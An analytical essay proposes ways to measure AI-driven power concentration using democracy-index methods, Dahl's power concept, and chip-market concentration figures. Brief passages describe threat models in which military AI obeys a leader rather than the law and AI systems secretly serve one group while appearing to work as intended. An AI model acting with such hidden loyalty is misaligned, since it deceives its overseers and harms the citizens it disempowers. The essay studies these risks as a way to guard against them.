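# Measuring AI-driven power concentration with the methods of democracy indices

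## What democracy indices do, and why AI calls for a similar measure

A democracy index is a number that sums up how democratic a country is in a given year. Research groups, advocacy organisations and companies have published such numbers since the 1970s, and officials, investors, scholars and journalists use them to compare countries and to follow one country over time. There is no measure of comparable standing for power concentration, in which one actor or a small group can secure the outcomes it wants against the resistance of most others. Some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring it about, and there are early proposals for tracking it, such as the AI Power Disparity Index, but nobody can yet look up whether power was more concentrated this year than last. The people who first put numbers on democracy also had an important concept with no agreed meaning and little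 that anyone could simply count. They built indices anyway, and a large critical literature now covers their methods and mistakes.

### Why AI could concentrate power

Rulers and owners have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse, stall or leave. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's analysis for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, starts from this dependence. The Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate. Anyone running something that large has to convince many people that it is good, or at least tolerable. If AI systems can do the work, the people who control those systems can go ahead without that support.

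AI could also make coups less dependent on human cooperation. A coup normally needs people to carry it out and others to stand aside. Hadshar describes military AI trained to obey a head of state rather than the law, and systems that secretly serve one person or group while appearing to work as intended. AI could weaken democracy more slowly by changing where governments get their revenue. Governments have selfish reasons to look after their citizens, because healthy people work, pay taxes and are less likely to rebel. If a few AI companies supplied most of the revenue instead, governments might still hold elections but have less reason to heed voters.

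It is uncertain how far any of this will go. Hadshar also lists forces that push the other way: competition could put equally capable AI in many hands, the leading developer's advantage could be short-lived, and AI could make government more transparent. By her figures, no country today earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. The need for cooperation was never a complete protection either, since a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. The argument depends on whether the number of people whose refusal would matter is falling, which could be tested with evidence.

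### The main democracy indices

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, draws on more than 4,000 country experts. Typically five or more experts rate each item independently, and a statistical model combines their ratings. The project publishes five indices, each using a different definition of democracy and a scale from 0 to 1. The latest edition covers 179 countries, and the series goes back to 1789.

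Freedom House, an American non-profit organisation, settles its ratings by discussion. For *Freedom in the World* (2026), 134 analysts answered 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties, proposed a score of 0 to 4 for each answer, and defended their scores at meetings with staff and outside advisers. The scores add up to a maximum of 100, and a conversion rule sorts countries into Free, Partly Free and Not Free. According to Freedom House, policymakers, journalists, academics and activists use the ratings regularly.

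Polity, a project of the Center for Systemic Peace, rates countries with more than 500,000 inhabitants on a scale from −10 to +10, going back to 1800. Its own coders score how leaders come to office, what constrains them and how political competition works. *V-Dem Comparisons and Contrasts with Other Measurement Projects* (Coppedge, Gerring et al., 2017) found that Polity was clearly the most used index in academic work. The project has since nearly stopped. The Center reports that its US government funding ended in February 2020, after a consultant had written an algorithm to automate the coding. The downloadable data end in 2018.

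The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research business within The Economist Group, scores 167 countries and territories from 0 to 10. Its *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) addresses business readers in particular and links low scores to operating risk. *Varieties of Measurement* (Møller and Skaaning, 2021) reports that one expert affiliated with the company assesses each country on 60 items, some of which come from opinion polls, and a central team then adjusts the results. EIU does not publish answers to individual items.

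Other scholars classify countries only as democracies or non-democracies, without measuring degrees. The dataset of Carles Boix, Michael Miller and Sebastian Rosato does this for each country in each year from 1800 onwards. This suits research on when democracies begin and collapse, but it can't capture small differences. Coppedge and colleagues point out that a similar yes-or-no dataset gives Papua New Guinea and Sweden the same mark.

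Aid agencies consult these numbers when they decide where to spend, and the Congressional Research Service's *Democracy in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025, updated August 2026) compiles several of them for US lawmakers. Because agencies and lawmakers use these scores, it matters that they can differ widely for the same events. The US scores below come from Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* and, for Polity, from a special notice by the Center for Systemic Peace.

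| Measure | Scale | Previous score | Score for 2025 | Drop as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIU | 0 to 10 | 7.85 | 7.65 | 2% |
| Freedom House | 0 to 100 | 84 | 81 | 3% |
| V-Dem (Liberal Democracy Index) | 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 18% |
| Polity | −10 to +10 | +8 | 0 (from 20 January) | 40% |

All four fell, but the largest drop is twenty times the smallest. Some of that gap comes from differences between the scales, and some from real disagreement. EIU's analysts wrote that American courts "held the line" in 2025 and so limited the decline. Polity's coders put the president in the category of unlimited executive authority. V-Dem, whose liberal index emphasizes constraints on the executive, was in between, with an uncertainty range of 0.51 to 0.62 around its estimate. A measure of power concentration would have to judge correctly whether courts and legislatures still restrain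 a leader, and experienced teams reached opposite conclusions about that in one well-documented country.

The worldwide findings also seemed to conflict. Semafor's *Democracy improves globally though gains are uneven, report says* (2026) contrasted EIU's finding of a recovery with V-Dem's finding that the gains of the past fifty years had almost vanished. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in method. EIU averaged over countries and compared 2025 with 2024, while V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) described the level of democracy for the average citizen, which gives populous countries more weight, and measured change since the 1970s.

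### The vocabulary of measurement

Suppose a sports teacher wants to rank pupils by physical fitness. Fitness is a latent variable, a quantity that nobody can observe directly, so the teacher has to estimate it from other evidence. A pupil's resting pulse and kilometre time are both indicators, meaning observed or rated quantities used as evidence about a concept. The teacher might combine pulse and running time into a score for endurance, and press-ups and grip into a score for strength. Endurance and strength are then components, parts of the concept with scores of their own. If the teacher averages the two scores into a single mark, that mark is an index.

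Suppose the teacher uses body weight as a shortcut for measuring fitness. The scales show the same figure three times in a row, so the measure has high reliability, which is the degree to which repeated or independent measurements give the same result. But a muscular rower comes out as unfit, so the measure has low validity, which is the degree to which it captures the concept it is named after. A quick look at each pupil in the gym is aimed more directly at fitness, but it is less reliable, because a colleague watching the same class might give quite different marks.

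In democracy indices, voter turnout is an indicator, freedom of expression is a component, and V-Dem's 0.57 for the United States is the value of an index. These indices are harder to check than the gym teacher's fitness marks, because no outside event settles how democratic a country was. The teacher can hold a race and see whether the marks predict who finishes first.

### Three tasks, and how indices have failed at them

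In 2002 the political scientists Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen reviewed the democracy indices then in use and divided the work of building one into three tasks. Conceptualization means deciding what the concept includes and how its parts fit together. Measurement means choosing indicators, sources and scales, and assigning scores. Aggregation means deciding whether to combine the scores and, if so, by what rule. They found no index that handled all three tasks satisfactorily, and reviewers still organise their criticism around them.

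Polity shows how a definition can go wrong. Its coders rated the United States as fully democratic throughout the twentieth century and for much of the nineteenth, although women, most Black Americans and many poor people could not vote for long stretches of that time. The rating follows from Polity's definition, which largely ignores who can vote. *Measuring Democracy*, a National Research Council review for the US government's aid agency, considers when American democracy would begin under other definitions. It begins in 1796 if a contested election is enough, in 1865 if a democracy cannot have slavery, in 1920 if women must have the vote, and in 1965 if Black southerners must be able to vote in practice.

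A definition can also be too broad. EIU counts political culture and public confidence as parts of democracy, and Møller and Skaaning object that this confuses democracy with its possible causes. Denmark, for example, rose from seventh to third place for 2025, which EIU attributes to growing public confidence in government, partly a rally-round-the-flag effect after the dispute with the United States over Greenland. But people can have more confidence in their government without having more control over it. Anyone measuring AI-driven power could make a similar mistake by counting a company's stock of computer chips as power, when it may only be a cause of power.

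Freedom House's early years are the standard example of a failure of measurement. Raymond Gastil at first produced the ratings alone, and in the 1970s and 1980s they were based heavily on the *New York Times* and a news digest, *Keesing's Contemporary Archives*. Newspapers cover the world unevenly. As the National Research Council notes, a paper with a reporter in Mexico and none in Central America will cover Central America in much less detail, and a rater who depends on that paper will have the same gap in information. Freedom House later moved to teams of analysts, but Coppedge and colleagues found no systematic effort to rescore the earlier years. Some of what looks like change in a country over the decades may therefore reflect changes in who scored it and which sources they used.

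The way an index combines its scores can produce results that conflict with its own concept of democracy. Freedom House adds up the points from 25 questions, four of which concern the rule of law. A hypothetical country with zero on those four and full marks on the rest would score 84 out of 100. It would also qualify as an "electoral democracy", which requires 7 points for the electoral process, 20 for political rights and 30 for civil liberties. Yet Freedom House justifies those cut-offs on the ground that a democratic electoral system requires some respect for the rule of law.

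Combining scores into one number may hide little about countries, because a country that does badly on one component tends to do badly on all. When the National Research Council examined Freedom House's 2007 scores, the seven groups of questions correlated with one another at 0.86 or more. This may be a fact about politics, or, as both the Council and Coppedge and colleagues suspect, raters may form a general impression of a country and let it influence every answer. In either case, a combined score could hide more when applied to AI, where one check on power might fail well before the others. Coppedge and colleagues report that most index builders add or average, and that they rarely justify the choice by reference to a definition of democracy. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation, scores 174 countries on many attributes of democracy but publishes no overall index, according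 to *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026).

### Why the existing scores are not enough

Existing democracy scores are the easiest measure to keep using, but they could miss AI-driven power concentration, partly because they rate countries and territories, while much of the power may be held by companies. Freedom House does ask whether outside forces such as economic oligarchies, large employers or private donors dominate people's political choices, but this covers companies only as influences on a state's voters and politicians. If a company's executives commanded millions of AI workers across several countries but bribed and threatened nobody, an analyst answering that question would have little reason to change a score.

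Democracy indices are also slow to register change. V-Dem's latest scores describe the situation on 31 December 2025 and appeared in March 2026, and EIU published its index on 7 April, so an event in January 2025 took more than a year to affect the published figures. Some ratings are updated even less often. V-Dem's experts rate the conduct of elections only in election years, so the American scores for 2025 carry over the ratings of the 2024 vote, which limits how far the electoral index could fall. In a fictional scenario that Hadshar uses to illustrate the danger, a company automates AI research and its rivals follow within months, so the decisive part of the race could fall between two annual editions.

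Monthly reporting can remedy the slowness of democracy indices. International IDEA's *Democracy Tracker Methodology and User Guide* (2026) describes reports that appear by the middle of each month. But the guide calls its method state-centric, and the reports deal mainly with what central governments and legislatures do.

The last difficulty is that democracy scores mostly register damage after it has occurred, which more frequent editions would not fix. Freedom House normally changes a score only after a real-world development, such as a crackdown on the media, although it occasionally records gradual shifts. This rule suits a record of rights, because raters should not mark a country down for something that might happen. But suppose an army replaces half its soldiers with machines controlled by a single office. The number of soldiers who could refuse an unlawful order would halve, but the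 government would have cancelled no election and closed no newspaper, so analysts could leave most of the 25 answers as they were. The score would fall once the office had used the machines against its opponents. Hadshar expects people who gain power in this way to use AI to entrench themselves. If that is right, the lower score would arrive when few people could still act on it. To give warning, a measure would have to register the replacement of the soldiers while it was under way.

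## Define what is to be measured

The phrase "too much power in too few hands" is too vague to score. People may use it to mean billionaires or dictators, and a measure that suits one meaning may be useless for the other. In *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post introducing her analysis, Hadshar wrote that there was no consensus yet on how to think about extreme power concentration, partly because people had not taken it seriously for long. Anyone building a measure therefore has to define power concentration before looking for data.

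### From a loose idea to a score

*Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) divides measurement into four levels. The first is the background concept, the whole range of meanings people attach to a word such as democracy or power. Researchers narrow this to a systematized concept, the particular meaning they adopt, usually with an explicit definition. They then choose indicators, and finally they score each case.

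For the worry about automated armies, the background concept is power concentration in all its senses. A researcher might systematize one part of it as the ability of a single office to use force against citizens without the cooperation of many other people. An indicator could be the share of armed units that have a human operator, so a country where 70% of units have one would score 0.7. But if one officer there supervises a thousand drones, all thousand would count as having a human operator, although only one person could refuse. A better indicator would be the number of people whose refusal would stop an operation. Adcock and Collier expect researchers to return to the higher levels in this way, and doing so may change the definition as well as the indicator.

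Keeping the levels apart also helps show what a disagreement is about. Adcock and Collier imagine a measure that gives Mexico 5 out of 10 for democracy in the years before 2000, when the long-dominant party lost the presidency. A critic may object that the indicator doesn't capture the researcher's own definition, perhaps because it gives credit for elections the opposition had little chance of winning. Another may reject the definition itself for leaving out social equality. Only the first objection concerns validity, while the second is a disagreement about what to measure, so better data won't settle it.

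Definitions are still not arbitrary, because a researcher who strays too far from established usage will be misunderstood. *Conceptualization and Measurement*, by Munck, Møller and Skaaning, also argues that measurement can begin before everyone agrees. It notes that the work of Joseph Schumpeter and Robert Dahl produced wide agreement on the core meaning of democracy, although disputes continue. It adds that a list of attributes is an incomplete definition, because the meaning also depends on how the attributes fit together. For example, a situation in which someone has gained power, most people have lost it, and nobody can undo the change is much rarer than one in which at least one of these is true.

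### Two definitions

Following the sociologist Max Weber, Stead and Hobbs define power in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026) as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. To count as extreme and AI-driven, a concentration of power must meet three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order must be so entrenched that it "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

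They list several ways each part could come about. An actor could acquire power through exclusive access to the best models, through control of chips and data centres, or by combining AI with an advantage it already has, such as a government's security service. Disempowerment can be political, economic, military or epistemic, where someone controls what people know and believe. Entrenchment could follow if leaders no longer needed the generals, officials or board members who can remove them today, or if most people's labour were no longer wanted, so that withholding it had no effect. Values built into AI systems might also outlast the ruler who chose them.

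The definition works well for sorting scenarios and deciding which deserve attention, as Stead and Hobbs intend, but it is harder to turn into a score. They give no cut-off for "severely". They also seem to mean a majority of humanity, since they write of global disempowerment. On that reading, a permanent dictatorship in the United States, home to about 4% of the world's people, would not qualify unless it also dominated other countries. Entrenchment is the hardest part to score, because the clearest evidence that nobody can reverse a distribution of power is that people have tried and failed, and by then it is too late for a warning. To provide a warning, an index would have to score how far each of the three parts has advanced, not just whether all three are complete.

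A different approach, from Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), treats power as a relation between people. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. A police officer who sends drivers down a side street has power over them, but a man on a street corner who commands them to keep to the right does not, because they would have done so anyway.

Dahl wanted any full statement about power to cover four things. The base is what an actor can draw on, such as a president's veto. The means are how the actor uses the base, for instance by threatening to veto a bill. The scope is the set of responses that the actor can affect, and the amount is how much the actor changes the probability of a response. Dahl wrote the amount as a subtraction:

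M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and p₂ is the probability of the same response if A does not act. In one of his examples, the Senate raises taxes with probability 0.4 if the president appeals for it on television and 0.1 otherwise, so M is 0.3. Subtracting p₂ matters in studies of AI lobbying because some of the bills a company opposes would have failed anyway. If a legislature drops 70% of the bills an AI company opposes but would have dropped 65% of them without any lobbying, M is only 0.05.

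Dahl's measure M can rank actors by power only when they want comparable things from comparable people. For example, Dahl could get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He saw no valid way to decide whether he or the police had more power, because the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability have no common scale.

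*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) follows Dahl and proposes to describe the power of each actor A over each actor B with six entries: bases, means, scope, degree (Dahl's "amount"), what A gives up to exert influence and what B gives up to comply. It starts with four groups of actors: the technology sector, governments, academia and civil society. For the technology sector's power over governments, for example, the bases include money and AI expertise, and the scope includes passing laws that favour the sector.

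The index is still a plan and has no scores yet. Kim and colleagues leave the choice of indicators, data sources and the final list of actors to a Delphi process. In this process, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds, see a summary of the group's answers after each round, and revise their own until the answers settle. Kim and colleagues prefer this to open discussion because the experts would be unequal in power, and people from civil society might keep quiet in front of people from technology companies. They intend to publish a profile of each actor, ratings for each pair of actors and a written report. Like Dahl, they doubt that a single number could describe an actor's total power, but they allow for combining some of the entries.

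The two definitions can lead to very different assessments of the same event. If technology companies hired away most of the AI researchers at universities, Kim and colleagues' AI Power Disparity Index would record a large shift in power, while Stead and Hobbs would see at most a step towards acquisition. If a defence minister used an automated army to arrest the rest of the cabinet, Stead and Hobbs would see a grave warning sign, but the index could miss it because the minister and the cabinet both belong to the group called government. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that none of their groups is monolithic, and suggest that the index could divide them further.

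### Choices that change the score

Dividing the groups into smaller ones quickly adds work. Four groups form 12 relations, because A's power over B and B's power over A need separate ratings. Kim and colleagues mention that the technology sector might become ten separate actors, which would make 13 actors and 156 relations. With six entries per relation, the experts would have to make 936 ratings. Scoring countries takes much less work, but democracy indices do that and can overlook a company that operates across borders. Scoring companies can miss a government's power, since a company with vast resources may be acting on that government's orders. A reasonable compromise is to score countries while looking for any actor, public or private, domestic or foreign, that could dominate them.

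*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) would count some AI systems as actors in their own right, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It argues that such systems already shape events in ways that nobody can fully attribute to a single person. Dahl, by contrast, limited power to relations among people. The difference matters if officials stop checking an AI system's recommendations. Under Dahl's definition, an analyst would have to find the person whose wishes the system carries out, whereas under the broader one the analyst could say that the system itself has gained power. Dahl's definition suits a measure of power in human hands, but it misses any power that no human holds.

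Index builders also have to separate exposure, which is how open a society is to power concentration, from outcome, which is how concentrated power already is. On a scale where 1 is worst, a democracy that has just automated its army might get 0.8 for exposure and 0.2 for outcome, while a dictatorship whose ruler still needs human soldiers might get 0.2 and 0.8. Both would average 0.5, although the democracy is in danger of losing its freedoms and the dictatorship lost them long ago. High exposure does not prove that power will become concentrated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that anyone who predicts that concentration will lead to permanent disempowerment has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

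Resources are easier to observe than control, but counting them does not show who has control. In Dahl's terms, resources are only bases of power, which have no effect until someone uses them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that market concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, and that it matters why concentration rose. Measures based on shares also overlook an actor's position in a network and the coalitions it can join, as *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) explains. In a parliament where two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2, any two parties can form a majority, so the smallest can be as decisive as the others. A small company could be decisive in the same way if it made a part that every advanced chip needed.

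Evidence of control can also mislead. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by influence, using votes from 1946 to 1954. They had no systematic record of who had worked for or against a bill before the vote, so they used each senator's own vote instead. A senator who merely guessed how the majority would vote, and voted with it, would have ranked at the top. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. In *Basics of Studying Power*, the sociologist Domhoff recommends combining four kinds of evidence with different weaknesses: who has the most of what people value, who holds important positions, who wins disputes, and whom well-informed people consider powerful. A chameleon might appear to win many disputes, but would be less likely to have a reputation for power.

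Some concentration of power is lawful and even desirable. Kim and colleagues don't aim for a score of zero, since governments should arguably have more power than companies to pass regulations. If a definition covers only illegitimate concentration, every score depends on a judgement of legitimacy, and a leader's supporters and opponents will disagree about that. If it ignores legitimacy, the score gets worse whenever a party wins a landslide. It seems better to ask whether people could still reverse the concentration. A party with a huge majority can lose the next election, and courts can strike down its laws in the meantime. This test would also identify a popular leader who abolished both safeguards by lawful votes.

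An index could also record whether anyone lost power when someone else gained it. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tests 24 language models with requests for help that differ in this way. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to weaken someone else, and 23.6% of requests to gain power by taking it from another party. These figures describe the behaviour of models and can't show how concentrated power is. But an index that made the same distinction would not count a company as having disempowered people if it became more capable without reducing anyone's say.

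Calling power concentration "AI-driven" is a causal claim. Dahl's M compares what B does with and without A's action. A researcher likewise has to compare the power concentration that exists with what would exist without AI. Suppose a country's score for independent courts falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in the five years after its government adopts AI surveillance. The government had been packing the courts for years, and on the earlier trend the score would have reached 0.5 anyway. AI could account for only 0.1 of the 0.4 drop, and even this estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued. Nobody can observe the same country without AI, and as the technology spreads there will be fewer countries without it to compare it with.

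This difficulty is a good reason to keep AI out of the definition of the outcome. Adcock and Collier mention that researchers who study the causal relationship between democracy and socioeconomic equality have to leave equality out of their definition of democracy. Testing whether AI concentrates power likewise requires a measure of concentration that does not include AI. Stead and Hobbs build AI into their definition, which is sensible for comparing AI scenarios but unsuitable for this test. Kim and colleagues are mainly interested in who has the power to shape AI, and an actor could have had much of that power before AI became important.

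### Too wide and too narrow

A definition that covers every unequal distribution of money or influence is too broad. Hadshar reports that more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, the world's three richest men together own more than $1 trillion, and almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. These are serious problems, but an index that included them all would start high for reasons that have little to do with AI. Hadshar also says global income inequality is falling, so the index might improve while a few people gained control of automated armies. Munck and colleagues raise a similar concern that a definition of democracy that includes citizens' economic equality may include something extraneous.

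Inequality can still serve as evidence. Domhoff reports studies in which Western democracies with stronger unions and more successful social democratic parties had more equal incomes. The distribution of income therefore seems to reflect who has power, but Domhoff insists that wealth and power are different.

A definition that recognises only coups is too narrow. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future United States that still holds elections, won by whichever candidate offers the most attractive material benefits, while a small group of oligarchs decides on foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. A measure based on coups would stay at zero throughout. Even without this scenario, it would probably stay at zero for decades, because mature democracies almost never have coups. It could also overstate concentration when a coup does happen, because,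 as Hadshar points out, seizing one institution is not yet power concentration in the extreme sense. No institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions.

### Five illustrative checks

The following five checks on power are only illustrations for use in the worked examples. No research group has tested them as a set, and a real index would probably need others, including free elections. For a given country, each check gets a check score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the check works fully and 0 means it is gone.

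| Check | What a score near 1 means | What a score near 0 means |
|---|---|---|
| Wide access to leading AI and chips | Many independent organisations can use systems close to the best | One company or office decides who can use them |
| Armed forces and police staffed by people who can refuse | A large operation needs many people, and they could refuse an unlawful order | A few people can carry out the operation with machines |
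| Courts and legislature that constrain in practice | Leaders sometimes lose cases and votes, and they comply | Leaders always win, or ignore their defeats |
| Independent information | People can learn of abuses from sources that leaders do not control | The same few people control the news and the AI systems that citizens ask for advice |
| Government dependence on the work and taxes of citizens | The state could not function for long without most citizens | A few AI companies supply the revenue and machines do the work |

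The check on armed forces and police matters partly because other safeguards depend on it. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that democracies prevent coups mainly through legitimacy, professional norms and the number of people who can block a decision. All of these work only if anyone trying to seize power needs many others to cooperate. The post also compares states that would live off AI revenue with oil states, which usually have a poor political record.

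Information is on the list because people need it to notice that the other checks are failing. In Hadshar's fictional scenario, citizens ask their AI advisers about a merger between two leading AI companies. Most of the advisers run on models from those companies, and they argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest.

Low scores for access, soldiers or public revenue mostly indicate exposure. A low score for courts and legislature is closer to an outcome, because it means leaders are already overcoming resistance. The scores don't show what caused them. For example, an oil-rich monarchy with a human army might score 0.9 for soldiers who can refuse and 0.1 for dependence on taxes without AI having affected either score.

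## Count what can be counted: chips, models, money and ownership

Wide access to leading AI and chips is probably the easiest of the five checks to quantify. Chip makers publish their revenue, cloud companies report what they spend on data centres, and customs offices record imports. An index builder with these data will usually start with the measures economists use for markets. These measures take minutes to compute, but the result depends heavily on what the builder decides to count.

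### Three measures of concentration

The top-n share is the combined market share of the n largest companies. If five companies rent out AI chips and hold 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the market, the top-2 share is 70%. This measure is easy to understand, but the choice of n is arbitrary and the total doesn't show how the leaders divide it. The top-2 share would also be 70% if the two largest companies held 35% each.

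The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) squares each share and adds up the squares:

50² + 20² + 15² + 10² + 5² = 3,250

Squaring the shares gives large companies extra weight. Scores range from close to 0 for a market of many tiny companies to 10,000 for a monopoly. Some researchers write shares as fractions, so a monopoly scores 1 and a market with an HHI of 3,250 scores 0.325. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is about three for a market at 3,250. US competition agencies treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the paper on the AI supply chain.

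The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when all companies have the same share and approaches 1 when one company out of many has everything. To compute it for n companies, rank them from smallest to largest and multiply each percentage share by its rank:

G = 2 × (sum of rank × share) / (n × 100) − (n + 1) / n

In the example, the sum is 1×5 + 2×10 + 3×15 + 4×20 + 5×50 = 400, so G = 800/500 − 6/5 = 0.4.

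The Gini can be a misleading measure of power. If two companies split a market equally, the Gini is 0, even though customers have only two sellers to choose from. The HHI of that market is 5,000. If five start-ups with almost no customers join the original market, its Gini jumps from 0.4 to 0.7 while the HHI stays at 3,250. Their arrival gives no one more power, so a measure of power concentration shouldn't rise. The HHI is therefore the better choice for this purpose, perhaps alongside a top-n share for readers who want a simpler number.

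### What the shares are shares of

Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia, an American chip designer, made 83% of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares, so it was at least 83², or 6,889. It was at most 7,178, the value if a single rival made the other 17% of sales.

The result is different when measured by computing power. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of all AI chip computing power at just over 60%, which implies an HHI of at least 3,600. The two figures cover different periods, but prices probably explain part of the gap. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, values the chips Google designs for itself at what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom. Nvidia's customers also pay for Nvidia's profit, so its share of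 spending is likely to be higher than its share of computing power.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower HHI than both earlier figures: 0.054 for compute and hardware, or 540 on the 10,000-point scale. That would normally describe a market with about 18 equal competitors. The figure is so low because the paper's shares are not shares of sales.

The team began with 36 developers of large AI models and searched Google for news of their deals, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model read more than 13,000 documents and extracted relationships between organisations, such as investments and supply contracts. The team checked 50 of these relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in every detail. For four of the other five, they could no longer check the source. To measure concentration, they included only established ties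 between companies and counted each kind of tie between the same two companies at most once a month. A company's share is its portion of all these monthly ties.

An order for 100,000 chips therefore counts as much as a small pilot project. Customers also take up part of the total, because every tie has a company at each end. If a monopolist has ten customers and one tie to each, the HHI based on sales is 10,000. Based on ties, the monopolist has 10 of the 20 ends, or 50%, and each customer has 5%, so the HHI is only 2,750. The compute and hardware data also mix chip makers with cloud companies, and sales with partnerships and investments. Cen and colleagues expect that shares of revenue would show higher concentration. Their figure of 540 describes how widely publicly reported dealings are spread, so it isn't comparable with the 1,800 mark.

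| Ties counted | Companies | Gini | Share of the top 10% | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 200 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 72.8% | 120 |
| Supply of goods and services | 1,705 | 0.831 | 79.2% | 250 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 540 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 260 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 360 |

The Gini values are high partly because hundreds of companies appear in the news only once or twice, so comparing rows is more informative than looking at the levels. Compute and hardware rank as most concentrated on all three measures, and models come second. This ranking is also somewhat uncertain, because the searches started from model developers and cover more distant companies less well.

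The trend is harder to interpret than the paper suggests. Between December 2022 and June 2026, the number of companies and ties per quarter rose, most steeply around the start of 2025. The Gini and the share of the top 10% fell during the first year and then climbed. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is increasing, and cite a third measure that also rose, 1 divided by the HHI. But by their own explanation, a rise in that measure means the ties have become more evenly spread. All three measures could rise together if more companies became well connected while an even larger number of minor ones entered the data, like the five start-ups in the earlier example. Inequality between companies would then have grown without a few companies becoming more dominant.

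### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The best public figures on chip ownership come from Epoch AI. It measures each chip's computing power in Nvidia H100 equivalents, based on how many simple operations the chip can perform per second. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Stead and Hobbs write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control more than two-thirds, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate because it would leave Meta and Oracle with less than 5% combined.

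Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI computing power, not counting smuggled chips. According to customs data in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. Smuggling could account for much of the difference between the two figures for China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, which would add about three percentage points to the 5%. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

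The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, which Epoch's ownership data count under the cloud company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips the leading developers had available in December 2025, whether owned or rented: 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. DeepMind's estimate ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it may well have had more than OpenAI. Together the five had about 6 million, or about 30% of the world total of roughly 20 million implied by Google's share.

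These estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns ownership informally, and some data centres belong partly to outside investors. The figures also go out of date quickly. Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips worth 2 million H100-equivalents in one quarter of 2026, equal to 40% of Google's total at the end of 2025, although Anthropic planned to buy some of them. H100-equivalents may also understate how far ahead a company with the newest chips is. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

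A simple way to turn an HHI into a check score is to divide it by 10,000 and subtract the result from 1. The table applies this to the figures so far. Where only the largest shares are known, the HHI is a minimum, so the check score is a maximum. For owners, the minimum assumes that the four companies ranked after Google have equal shares.

| What is counted | Largest share | HHI | Check score |
|---|---|---|---|
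| Value of chips sold, by supplier | Nvidia, 83% | 6,889 to 7,178 | 0.28 to 0.31 |
| Computing power, by supplier | Nvidia, over 60% | at least 3,600 | at most 0.64 |
| Computing power, by owner | Google, about 25% | at least 1,150 | at most 0.88 |
| Computing power, by country | United States, 72% | at least 5,280 | at most 0.47 |
| Reported ties in compute and hardware | not stated | 540 | 0.95 |

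Depending on what they count, index builders could report that this check has nearly gone or that it works almost perfectly, without making an arithmetic error. The definition of the check has to determine what to count. If access means that many independent organisations can use systems close to the best, owners and users are the right things to count. The number of suppliers also matters, but for a different reason.

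### Chokepoints

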